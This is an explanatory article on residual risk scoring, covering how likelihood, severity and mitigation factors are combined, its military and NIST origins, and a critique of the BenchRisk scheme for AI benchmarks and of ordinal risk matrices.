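# Residual risk scores: how likelihood, severity and mitigations are multiplied, and where the method fails

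## What residual risk is and why it is scored

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. People still die in cars while wearing seat belts, and a chatbot with a content filter still occasionally gives a harmful answer. Engineers, security officers and, more recently, people who evaluate AI systems score residual risk to decide what to fix first, which of two systems is safer, and whether a system is safe enough to use. They usually rate how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, multiply the two ratings, and reduce the product for each safeguard. The method and most of its vocabulary come from aerospace and weapons engineering in the 1960s and 1970s.

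### The basic terms

A failure mode is a specific way a system can fail to do what people rely on it for. People rely on a car to bring them home unhurt, and one failure mode is that the driver strikes the steering wheel in a crash. The likelihood of a failure mode is the probability that it occurs over a stated unit, such as one year of driving, or a rating that stands in for that probability. Its severity is how bad the consequences are if it occurs, expressed as a measured loss (medical costs, days off work) or a rating. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or the severity, such as a seat belt. Inherent risk is the risk before counting any mitigations, here the risk of driving without a seat belt. Residual risk is the risk that remains after counting them, here the risk of driving with the belt on.

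Whether a mitigation lowers likelihood or severity depends partly on how the analyst words the failure mode. If the failure mode is "the car crashes", a seat belt lowers only the severity, because it does not prevent crashes. If the failure mode is "the driver strikes the steering wheel", the belt lowers the likelihood. Either wording works, as long as the analyst does not count the same protection twice.

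The same terms fit a chatbot that answers health questions. One failure mode is that it recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine. Suppose this happens in 1 of every 1,000 requests about doses. The company then adds a filter, a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it, and the filter catches nine in ten dangerous replies. Its reduction factor, the fraction by which it lowers the likelihood, is 0.9, so the residual likelihood is 1 in 10,000. The severity doesn't change, because a dangerous reply that gets past the filter does as much harm as before. The residual likelihood is per request, so a service that handles a million such requests a year should still expect about 100 dangerous replies a year.

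### Expected loss

The cleanest way to combine likelihood and severity is expected loss, which multiplies each possible outcome's probability by its loss and adds up the results. The invented figures below describe one request to the chatbot before the company adds the filter.

| Outcome of one request | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reply | 0.999 | $0 | $0 |
| Dangerous reply, user ignores it | 0.0009 | $0 | $0 |
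| Dangerous reply, user needs hospital care | 0.000099 | $20,000 | $1.98 |
| Dangerous reply, user dies | 0.000001 | $10,000,000 | $10.00 |
| Total | 1 | | $11.98 |

The expected loss is about $12 per request, or $12 million over a million requests. Most of it comes from an outcome with a probability of one in a million. A filter that stops 90 percent of dangerous replies, regardless of their consequences, cuts the expected loss to about $1.20 per request. If the filter instead stops 90 percent of the harmless and hospital cases but always misses the fatal one, it still catches about 90 percent of dangerous replies, but the expected loss falls only to $10.20. Measuring how much a filter reduces risk therefore requires knowing which replies it blocks, as well as how many.

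Expected loss is an average, so it doesn't show how the loss is spread. Frequent small claims and a rare catastrophe can have the same expected loss, though most companies would prefer one to the other.

### Ratings and measurements

The calculation works because probabilities and dollars are measured on ratio scales, where zero means none and twice the number means twice the quantity. Many risk assessments have no such figures and instead use ordinal scales, whose numbers give an order but not distances or ratios.

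The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US military standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, defines four severity categories, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible). Each category covers injuries, environmental damage and a range of monetary loss. Category 1 starts at $10 million, category 2 at $1 million and category 3 at $100,000, with anything less in category 4. A loss of $5 million therefore falls in category 2 and a loss of $500,000 in category 3. The category numbers show that the first loss is worse, but not that it is ten times as large. Multiplying a likelihood of 0.001 by a loss of $500,000 gives an expected loss of $500. Multiplying a likelihood level of 2 by a severity level of 3 gives 6, which has no unit and depends for its meaning on how someone chose the levels.

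The US standards agency NIST distinguishes three approaches in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). Quantitative assessment uses numbers whose meaning and proportions hold both inside and outside the assessment. Qualitative assessment uses words, such as "very low" to "very high". Semi-quantitative assessment uses bins or representative numbers that have a meaning only within the scheme. NIST gives the example of a scale from 0 to 100 divided into five bins, including 36 to 70 and 71 to 85. It regards the difference between 70 and 71 as fairly insignificant even though they fall in different bins, but it regards the difference between 36 and 70, which share a bin, as significant. Most of the scores that AI evaluators produce are semi-quantitative, so although they look like measurements, their users have to remember what the numbers stand for in the scheme.

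### Where the method comes from

The oldest forerunner of residual risk scoring is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list every way each part of a system can fail and trace the effects of each failure. NASA originally developed failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which also ranks the failures, to improve the reliability of space hardware, according to the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993). The Department of Defense set out the method in *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). An analyst takes one part at a time, assumes that it alone has failed, and records the effect on the part, on the assembly around it and on the whole system. The analyst then assigns each failure mode to one of four severity categories, based on its worst potential consequence, and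 ranks the failure modes by severity and probability together.

Where failure rates are available, the ranking rests on a genuine multiplication. The Reliability Analysis Center gives the criticality of a failure mode as

C = β × α × λ × t

where λ is the failure rate of the part, α is the share of its failures that take this particular form, t is the length of the mission, and β is the probability that such a failure leads to the loss of the mission. The center's example is a transistor that fails 0.12345 times per million hours, with 9 percent of the failures being an open circuit. Over a mission of 1,000 hours, and assuming that an open circuit ends the mission half the time, the criticality is about 5.6 in a million. Every factor in that product is a rate, a fraction or a duration, and engineers can estimate each from test or field data. Without failure rates, analysts fall back on five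 lettered levels from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", which they assign by judgment.

A parallel line of military standards started from hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident, instead of from the failures of parts. In the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) the section on risk assessment already has two headings, hazard severity and hazard probability. Later editions joined them in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other and a risk level in each cell. These are the levels in the 2012 edition, set out here with severity down the side and likelihood across the top:

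| | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2: critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3: marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4: negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The analyst picks a row and a column in this table, writes down a code such as 3D, and reads off the level, without multiplying anything. Other matrices number the rows and columns and multiply the numbers, a practice with well-known critics. The Department of Defense also has a sixth probability level, "eliminated", for hazards that are no longer present. It does not accept training, warnings or protective equipment alone as grounds for that level, so a hazard controlled only by those measures always leaves some residual risk.

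The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C* has a separate heading for "residual risk", and under *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) programs had to report it to an authority that would formally accept it. The 2012 edition dropped the term. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the new definitions, gives two reasons. Since 2007 the department had required acceptance before any exposure to a known hazard, whereas the older concept called for it at only one point. The concept had also encouraged programs to "close" hazards and stop looking for further reductions. The 2012 edition has separate terms for the first assessment (initial risk), the risk during a particular test or deployment (event risk) and the level that the program plans to reach (target risk). The objection is relevant to scoring because a residual risk score always describes one set of mitigations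 at one time.

In information security, the NIST guide SP 800-30, first published in 2002, treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact but leaves each organization to choose its own formula for combining them. It splits likelihood into two estimates, the chance that an event happens and the chance that it then causes harm, both over a specific time frame.

### What AI evaluators borrowed

Two papers show how the method reached AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapted the military hazard matrix. The assessor gives each hazard a risk index, adds mitigations, recalculates the index, and repeats until no undesirable risk is left. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchRisk, which scores how far people can rely on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models.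 BenchRisk builds on the NIST guide and takes its four severity bands from the military standard.

BenchRisk replaces NIST's "threats" with "failure modes", a term from reliability engineering. McGregor and colleagues explain that a threat implies somebody is trying to exploit the benchmark, while a failure mode does not. That fits the everyday meaning of "threat" better than NIST's definition, which also covers human error, equipment failure and natural disasters. The bigger change is in what the assessor has to estimate. For a hostile threat, NIST bases likelihood on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, and warns of "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a safeguard by attacking somewhere else. A list of failure modes doesn't naturally account for that response, so it suits a chatbot that gets doses wrong by accident better than one whose users reword their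 questions until the filter lets an answer through.

Risk scoring for AI keeps the multiplication but uses ratings in place of the measured failure rates in the transistor example. The Department of Defense excluded software from its 1980 procedure. Khlaaf argues that failure mode and effects analysis suits hardware because parts fail at random and at known rates, whereas software fails systematically, through flaws in its design. Khlaaf adds that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, and therefore leaves open how to determine the likelihood of a hazard. BenchRisk uses expert judgment to rate it.

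### Three uses of a score

Assessors use residual risk scores to rank the problems in one system, to compare systems, and to decide whether to deploy a system. The scores have to meet a higher standard for each use than for the one before.

An engineer reads a failure analysis to learn which problem to work on first, so the scores only need to put the problems in the right order. It makes no difference whether the worst one scores 8 or 80. The Reliability Analysis Center similarly advises readers to treat subjectively derived criticality numbers only as indicators of relative severity.

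Comparing systems also requires meaningful distances between risk levels. Suppose chatbot A has one high and one low risk, and chatbot B has two medium ones. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 4, A totals 5 and B totals 4, so B looks safer. If they count as 1, 3 and 4, A still totals 5 but B totals 6, so A looks safer. Both scales put the levels in the same order, but the different distances between them reverse the result. The comparison also assumes that whoever rated the two chatbots meant the same thing by "medium".

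To decide whether to release A, a company needs to know its absolute level of risk. Knowing that A carries half the risk of B is not enough, since both risks could be intolerable or both trivial. The company needs to know how much harm to expect, over what period and among how many users, so that it can weigh the harm against the benefits or compare it with a limit. NIST considers quantitative assessment the most effective support for such cost-benefit analysis. An organization can also set rules for who may accept each level of risk. Rodriguez explains that in the US military, a program manager may accept a medium or low risk, a serious one goes to the program executive officer, and only the acquisition executive of the service or agency can accept a high one. Such rules make the decision orderly, but they still depend on someone having thought about what level of harm "high" represents.

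### The general shape of a scheme

Schemes differ in their scales and labels, but most go through four steps: rate, multiply, reduce, add up. Take the chatbot again, with ratings between 0 and 1. The assessor rates dangerous dose advice at 0.5 for likelihood and 0.8 for severity, and rude replies at 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying gives inherent risks of 0.40 and 0.12. The filter does nothing about rudeness, but the assessor credits it with a reduction factor of 0.7 against dangerous advice, which leaves 30 percent of the 0.40, or 0.12. Adding up the two failure modes gives an inherent risk of 0.52 and a residual risk of 0.24. With one mitigation per failure mode, the whole scheme fits on a line:

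residual risk = sum over failure modes of likelihood × severity × (1 − reduction factor)

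## A complete scheme worked through: BenchRisk

BenchRisk applies the same four steps as the chatbot example to a benchmark, where the harm is a bad decision by someone who trusted it. Suppose a hospital chooses a chatbot for its patients by picking the model with the highest score on a safety benchmark. If the developer trained that model on the benchmark's questions, the score is too high, and patients get a less safe chatbot than the hospital thinks it chose. McGregor and colleagues define a benchmark's failure modes as the ways it could give users faulty information for a real-world decision.

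The scores from a single set of BenchRisk ratings are meant to help users avoid unreliable benchmarks, help benchmark authors decide what to fix first, and let people compare benchmarks.

BetterBench, an earlier scheme for grading benchmark quality, defines a benchmark as something a community of researchers adopts to compare methods. McGregor and colleagues keep most of that definition but replace the researchers with users who need to make decisions. The change matters because researchers usually want the test questions published so that others can repeat the experiment, while a user such as a hospital is better off if no developer has seen them. McGregor and colleagues accept that some of their mitigations make a benchmark less useful to science, and recommend them only for benchmarks that people will use to make real decisions.

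### The failure modes and mitigations

The scheme has 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, which McGregor and colleagues collected while analyzing 26 benchmarks. They sort the failure modes into five dimensions and score each dimension separately. The table gives one failure mode from each dimension, with a mitigation for it.

| Dimension | What can go wrong | Example of a failure mode | Example of a measure against it |
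|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The questions miss much of what the benchmark claims to cover | The task is too broad for reasonable coverage | Narrow the stated scope to what the questions cover |
| Intelligibility | Users misread the results | Users do not understand the chart of scores | Study how potential users read the results |
| Consistency | Chance moves the scores too much | The program that marks the answers performs poorly for every model | Improve the marking until tests show that it is adequate |
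| Correctness | The scores lean in one direction | The authors of the questions used a language model to write them | Have the benchmark's creators write every question themselves |
| Longevity | The scores become less meaningful over time | Developers can run the benchmark as often as they like | Restrict evaluation on demand |

The list began in 2024, when the engineering consortium MLCommons released version 0.5 of a safety benchmark and noted the "issues" that might give people a false sense of safety, along with any "fixes". More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the next version, AILuminate, and found many more. McGregor and colleagues moved on to BBQ, a test of social bias, and to the questions in BetterBench, which gave them five new failure modes and 19 new mitigations. By their seventh, eighth and ninth sources, additions were much rarer, and they felt confident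 enough to process the remaining benchmarks in parallel.

They did not expand the list for three benchmarks that run models inside simulators, because covering simulator failures would have required many new entries. They also added a catch-all failure mode, in which a benchmark's makers overlook a problem peculiar to their own benchmark. Most of its mitigations make peer review easier, on the reasoning that outside reviewers tend to find such problems.

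### The ratings

Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, which falls into one of four bands.

| Severity | Band | Possible effect on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.00 | Catastrophic | Immediate, irreversible and complete loss of usefulness |
| 0.50 to just under 0.75 | Critical | Significant reduction in one of the five dimensions |
| 0.25 to just under 0.50 | Degraded | Moderate reduction |
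| Under 0.25 | Marginally degraded | Minor reduction |

BenchRisk takes its number of bands from the military standard but has no equivalent of that standard's dollar thresholds. Its bands are equally wide, and only the words "significant", "moderate" and "minor" distinguish the lower three.

BenchRisk gives severity more attention than most AI safety benchmarks do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and recommended measuring risk as severity times likelihood. They found that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and that only 14 of those base the levels on a source such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. BenchRisk's four bands would meet that criterion because they come from a published standard, but a committee uses its own judgment to decide whether a particular failure mode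 belongs at 0.8 or 0.6.

McGregor and colleagues define likelihood as a factor based on a subjective estimate of the probability that a failure mode will occur and affect reliability. They do not tie it to a unit such as one year or one use of the benchmark. Every failure mode starts at a likelihood of 1.0, which they describe as a worst-case view.

### The algorithm

Each mitigation has two reduction factors, one for likelihood and one for severity, and either can be zero. To score a benchmark on one dimension, the assessor goes through these steps:

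1. List the dimension's failure modes and the mitigations against them that the benchmark's makers have adopted. Set the score to 0.
2. Take one failure mode. Set its likelihood to 1.0 and its severity to the rating on the list.
3. For each adopted mitigation, subtract from the likelihood the current likelihood times the mitigation's likelihood factor. Do the same for severity with the severity factor.
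4. Multiply the final likelihood by the final severity, find the difference between that product and the starting risk, and add the difference to the score.
5. Go on to the next failure mode, and report the score after the last one.

For a single failure mode with a single mitigation, the points come to

points = | L × S − 1.0 × s |, with L = 1.0 − 1.0 × a and S = s − s × b

where s is the starting severity, a is the likelihood factor and b is the severity factor. The vertical bars turn the negative difference into a positive number of points. They would do the same for a positive difference, so a measure that made matters worse would also earn points if anyone entered it with a negative factor.

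Step 3 works on the current value, so two mitigations that each halve the likelihood reduce it to 0.25 of its original value. A program that implements the scheme must carry out step 4 once per failure mode, after the last mitigation. If it added the difference after every mitigation, the two halvings would add 0.5 and then 0.75 for a failure mode of severity 1.0, a total of 1.25 points for a risk that started at 1.0.

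### Reading the residual risk

Unlike in most risk scoring, a higher score in BenchRisk is better, because it measures how much risk the mitigations have removed. The assessor calculates the residual risk, L × S, in step 4 and then subtracts it from the starting risk to get the score. Subtracting the score from the starting severity gives the residual risk again.

McGregor and colleagues publish the scores on a scale from 0, where the mitigations remove no known risk, to 100, where they remove all of it. AILuminate scores 75 for longevity, so about a quarter of the known longevity risk remains. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to, scores 4, so about 96 percent remains.

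The points for one failure mode can mislead a reader who doesn't know its severity. A benchmark that earns 0.2 points against a failure mode of severity 0.2 has removed the whole risk, but if it earns 0.7 points against a failure mode of severity 0.9, a risk of 0.2 remains.

### Two worked examples

Failure mode 46 is that developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times. They can keep adjusting a model and retain whichever version scores best, so the score rises even if the model is no better at anything else. The severity is 0.8. Mitigation 67, restricting or avoiding evaluation on demand, has a likelihood factor of 0.7 and a severity factor of 0. The likelihood falls from 1.0 to 0.3 and the severity stays at 0.8, so the residual risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The benchmark earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points, which McGregor and colleagues round to 0.6. AILuminate's operators have adopted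 the mitigation and WinoGrande's have not, so WinoGrande keeps the full risk of 0.8.

Failure mode 25, which has a severity of 0.9, is that developers build the benchmark's marking program or its correct answers into the system being tested. AILuminate uses a language model to judge whether each reply is safe. A developer with access to that judge could use it to block every reply it would mark as unsafe and get a perfect safety score. AILuminate's operators therefore keep the judge private (mitigation 28), which earns about 0.7 points. WinoGrande gets no points for privacy, but it earns about 0.8 for mitigation 93 because it marks answers against a fixed list, and developers have no legitimate reason to build such a list into a product.

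| Failure mode | Benchmark | Mitigation | Starting risk | Points | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46: unlimited runs | AILuminate | 67: restrict evaluation on demand | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 46: unlimited runs | WinoGrande | None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25: marking program or answers inside the tested system | AILuminate | 28: keep them private | 0.9 | About 0.7 | About 0.2 |
| 25: marking program or answers inside the tested system | WinoGrande | 93: mark against a fixed list | 0.9 | About 0.8 | About 0.1 |

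Rounding affects the last column more than it affects the points. A rounded 0.7 can stand for anything from 0.65 to 0.75, which puts AILuminate's residual risk between 0.15 and 0.25. WinoGrande's is between 0.05 and 0.15. The two benchmarks could have nearly the same residual risk, or AILuminate could have five times as much.

The higher credit for WinoGrande is also questionable. A fixed answer list prevents a developer from unintentionally spoiling the test by adding a safety filter for good reasons, but it doesn't stop a developer who has the answers and wants to cheat. McGregor and colleagues say that BenchRisk, unlike BetterBench, presumes an adversarial relationship with developers, so it seems strange to rate a mitigation that works only on honest developers above secrecy.

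There is good evidence that secrecy helps. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. This suggests the model had memorized the older answers. They also point out that a benchmark becomes less secret with use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it, which can keep a copy. BenchRisk's reduction factors are fixed numbers, so a private benchmark gets the same credit after its hundredth test as after its first.

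Whether a failure mode applies can depend on its exact wording, as it did for the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. Contestants made roughly 10,000 evaluations over four years of competitions, and the organizers suspect that this was enough for the contestants' systems to become fitted to the test. McGregor and colleagues did not count this under failure mode 46, because 10,000 evaluations is not "unlimited", and proposed a new failure mode instead. The example also makes the "catastrophic" label look too strong, because that band describes an immediate loss and ARC-AGI degraded over years of repeated runs.

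### Two versions of the formula

McGregor and colleagues illustrate failure mode 46 with a calculation that differs from their algorithm. The illustration subtracts the severity factor from the severity (0.8 − 0.0), while the algorithm subtracts the severity times the factor (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.0). The results match only when the factor is zero, as it is here, or the severity is exactly 1.0. The table keeps the severity at 0.8 and the likelihood factor at 0.7, and varies the severity factor.

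| Severity factor | Severity left, algorithm | Severity left, illustration | Points, algorithm | Points, illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

In the last row, subtraction produces a negative severity and awards more points than the 0.8 that could be removed. The algorithm is almost certainly the intended version, because McGregor and colleagues write that two mitigations of 0.5 leave a likelihood of 0.25, whereas subtraction would leave zero. The algorithm is therefore the version to use when recomputing a score by hand.

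### Who decides that a mitigation is in place

Each mitigation is a yes-or-no question about the benchmark. A "yes" earns the full reduction factor and a "no" earns nothing, so operators who allow one run a year get the same credit for restricting evaluation as those who allow fifty.

For most of the 26 benchmarks, McGregor and colleagues answered the questions from research papers, websites and blog posts. Two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed. If they had to clarify the description of a failure mode or a mitigation to reach agreement, they applied the new wording to every benchmark. When five of the co-authors later scored BBQ separately, their agreement was only moderate.

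Because the scoring relies on public documents, a "no" can mean either that the benchmark's makers did not take the measure or that they took it and did not write about it. McGregor and colleagues say that their scores are therefore biased low and the residual risks biased high. The bias should be largest for benchmarks with little public documentation, which may not be the least reliable.

Their remedy is to let benchmark authors score their own benchmarks. For three benchmarks, the authors had already entered their own answers, and the BenchRisk team then confirmed them. In future versions, benchmark authors will state that they have adopted a mitigation and have done nothing since to undo it, such as sharing the test data with a paying partner. They will not have to supply evidence. McGregor and colleagues argue that a research paper is no better as evidence, because it too is only the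 authors' word.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a paper's authors risk embarrassment if readers find that its claims don't match published data, while outsiders can't easily check whether a company turns down requests for extra test runs. Truong and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest where the same organization builds a benchmark, runs the tests and sells access or advice. They recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the benchmark measures, how it works and why its results are valid. They also mention outside audits as one way to earn trust. BenchRisk could similarly ask for an auditor to confirm how many runs each developer had, without revealing any questions.

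### What its authors assume

In its guide, NIST asks assessors to state their purpose, scope, assumptions, sources and method. McGregor and colleagues list only one assumption, that the organization behind a benchmark will describe it faithfully. When organizations score their own benchmarks, the scores depend almost entirely on that assumption. The arithmetic also depends on assumptions they don't list, such as that a failure mode is equally severe for every user. A hospital choosing a chatbot this month has little reason to care whether the benchmark will still work in three years, but this matters a great deal to a regulator writing a rule around it. Separate scores for the five dimensions help, because the hospital can ignore longevity, but within each dimension the same severities apply to everyone.

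McGregor and colleagues acknowledge biases in their list. They spent the most time on the first few benchmarks, so the list covers those benchmarks' problems and fixes best, and they expect this to favor them. They also expect an effect that works against the early benchmarks, since they were less likely to notice failures that a later benchmark avoids by design. AILuminate was among the first benchmarks they scored, shares an author with BenchRisk, and has the highest average score of the 26. Its makers had worked through many of the listed problems, so one would expect a high score even from impartial scoring. But AILuminate is still a poor test of whether the scheme can recognize a reliable benchmark that McGregor and colleagues did not help make. They believe BenchRisk itself would score well on every dimension except correctness, because of such biases.

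Anyone can propose adding or changing a failure mode or mitigation through the project's public code repository, and the maintainers decide what to accept into the next version. There is little sign that the scheme has grown so far. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk*, a page in a database that reuses the scores, still listed 57 failure modes, 196 mitigations and 26 benchmarks in June 2026, although the lab may not have updated its original copy.

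When the list grows, published scores will change even for benchmarks that stay the same. Suppose the failure modes in a dimension have severities totaling 10, and a benchmark's mitigations remove 6, for a score of 60. If the maintainers add a failure mode of severity 0.8 and the benchmark has no mitigation against it, the score falls to 6 out of 10.8, or about 56. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the list.

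## What multiplying likelihood by severity assumes

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected loss if the likelihood is a probability over a stated unit and the severity is the average loss when the failure happens. For example, a probability per year times a loss in euros gives a risk in euros per year (*Definition of Risk*, in an online engineering textbook from TU Delft).

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected loss only if severity is the average loss, as the health chatbot example shows. Before the company added a filter, a dangerous reply had a probability of 0.001 per request and the expected loss was $11.98, so the average loss per dangerous reply was $11,980. Most dangerous replies cost nothing and a very few cost $10 million. An assessor might naturally rate severity by the worst outcome or the most common one instead. Using the worst outcome, as the Department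 of Defense's 1980 procedure requires, gives 0.001 times $10 million, or $10,000 per request, which is more than 800 times the expected loss. Using the most common outcome gives zero.

A mitigation can also change the average severity. The filter that stops 90 percent of the harmless and hospital cases but always misses the fatal one lowers the likelihood of a dangerous reply to about 0.0001. It also raises the average loss per dangerous reply to about $101,000, because a larger share of the remaining replies are fatal. An assessor who leaves the severity at $11,980 will calculate a residual risk of $1.21 per request instead of $10.20. Assessors therefore have to estimate severity again after each mitigation, even one that seems to affect only the likelihood.

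### What an average leaves out

Suppose one hazard costs a company $1 million every year, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of costing it $1 billion. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year. A company with annual profits of $20 million can treat the certain loss as an ordinary expense, but losing $1 billion would bankrupt it. Over 50 years, the certain loss adds up to $50 million, while the rare one will probably cost nothing but has about a 5 percent chance of bankrupting the company.

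*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposed a definition that keeps this difference. It splits the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list of "triplets", each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. The table of outcomes for one chatbot request has this form. Calculating the expected loss reduces the list to a single number, from which the list can't be recovered.

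A second table in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* adds cumulative probabilities. The analyst arranges the scenarios from the smallest loss to the largest and, for each one, adds up its probability and those of all the worse ones. The result is the chance of losing at least that much. For the company's two hazards, it looks like this:

| Hazard | Chance of losing at least $1 million in a year | Chance of losing at least $1 billion in a year |
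|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of $1 million | 1 | 0 |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 |

But such a list doesn't always produce a ranking. The certain loss is worse in the left column and the rare loss is worse in the right one, so the company has to decide how much more it minds a bankruptcy than an annual bill. It can put that decision into the formula by replacing each loss with a number for how much the loss matters to whoever bears it. Aven (2010) lists the result, "expected disutility", among rival definitions of risk, alongside expected loss and the triplets. If the company thinks the harm grows with the square of the loss, the certain $1 million counts as 1 and the rare $1 billion counts as 0.001 × 1,000², or 1,000.

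Kaplan and Garrick also extended their definition to cover uncertainty (how sure the analyst is of the probabilities) and completeness (whether the list leaves anything out). Aven explains that a probability can mean two things. In a unique situation, such as the launch of a new kind of product, it expresses someone's degree of belief. Where similar situations repeat, it is a long-run frequency that the analyst has to estimate. For a given severity, a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 produces the same score whether it comes from a million logged requests or a hunch, although the company should rely much more on the logged requests.

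### When the numbers are ratings

Most schemes multiply a likelihood rating by a severity rating, each often from 1 to 5. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) objects that ordinal ratings don't even support addition, let alone multiplication. Krisper remarks that people would hesitate to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but that doing so seems plausible once numbers replace the words.

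How much multiplying the ratings distorts the risk depends on what the steps on each scale represent. On many risk scales, each step is roughly ten times the one before, as with the dollar thresholds in the military standard. For example, likelihood ratings of 1 to 5 might represent yearly probabilities from 0.00001 to 0.1, and severity ratings of 1 to 5 might represent losses from $100 to $1 million.

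| Likelihood and severity ratings | Probability per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Ratings multiplied | Ratings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.001 | $10,000 | $10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.0001 | $100,000 | $10 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.00001 | $1,000,000 | $10 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.0001 | $10,000 | $1 | 6 | 5 |

The top three hazards have the same expected loss but score 9, 8 and 5 when the assessor multiplies. The hazard in the last row has a tenth of the expected loss of the rare disaster above it, yet it scores higher. Adding the ratings puts all four in the right order, because each rating counts powers of ten and multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents:

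expected loss = 10^(likelihood rating + severity rating − 5) dollars per year

Multiplying likelihood by severity tends to rank middling hazards above rare disasters, which is a bad bias for a safety assessment. This happens because, when two ratings have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal.

The order can even depend on which end of the scale is called 1. Some organizations give the most likely and most severe hazards a 1 and treat low products as the most urgent. The ratings 3 and 3 then stay the same, 2 and 4 become 4 and 2, and 1 and 5 become 5 and 1. The products are still 9, 8 and 5, but the 5 is now the most urgent and the 9 the least. In a study of the oil industry, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked at 30 papers that used such scores (summarized in JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, 2014). Five gave the highest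 ratings a 1, and 25 gave the lowest ratings a 1. Adding avoids this problem too, since each of the three hazards totals 6 either way.

Multiplying a rating by a reduction factor causes the same problem. On a scale where each point represents a tenfold change in likelihood, a mitigation that stops 90 percent of failures should lower the rating by one point, and one that stops 70 percent should lower it by about half a point. If an assessor instead multiplies a rating of 4 by 0.3, the result is 1.2, which represents a likelihood about 630 times lower. BenchRisk's scales run from 0 to 1 and look more like probabilities, but its four severity bands don't establish that a failure mode rated 0.8 is twice as bad as one rated 0.4.

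The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds its ratings instead of multiplying them. Engineers rate each hazardous situation for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4, for how often drivers are in that situation) and controllability (1 to 3, with 3 the hardest to control). Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. A total of 7 puts the hazard in class A, 8 in B, 9 in C and 10 in D, which has the strictest development requirements. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

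Adding the ratings doesn't settle where one rating ends and the next begins. Exposure rating 2 covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and rating 3 covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. Krisper asks which rating applies to a situation that occurs six times a year. Engineers can also measure exposure as a share of operating time rather than a frequency, which may give a different rating. The choice matters because, according to Krisper, moving a product from class D to class C can halve the development effort. Addition also works only if a step represents the same ratio on every scale. If a severity step is a threefold increase and a likelihood step is a tenfold increase, a plain sum gives severity too much weight.

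Other formulas are in use as well. Brayé, Bricout and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming*, list three ways to combine a likelihood and a severity between 0 and 1: their mean, their product, and the likelihood times the square of the severity. A panel of experts usually picks one. The choice can matter more than the ratings do, as these three invented hazards show:

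| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Mean | Product | Likelihood × severity² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent nuisance | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.50** | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Middling fault | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.16** | 0.064 |
| Rare serious harm | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.14 | **0.098** |

Each formula ranks a different hazard first. The mean is also flawed because a harm that never happens still scores half its severity. Squaring the severity is reasonable for someone who minds a loss twice as large more than twice as much, provided the severity ratings measure the size of the loss.

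### Risk priority numbers

Many failure analyses add a third rating, detection, to the multiplication. The risk priority number is severity × occurrence × detection, usually with each rated from 1 to 10, where a high detection rating means that the failure is hard to detect. The thousand possible combinations produce only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000. A failure mode with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 2 scores 40, the same as one with severity 2, occurrence 4 and detection 5, even though a severity of 10 can mean a threat to people's safety and a severity of 2 an annoyance.

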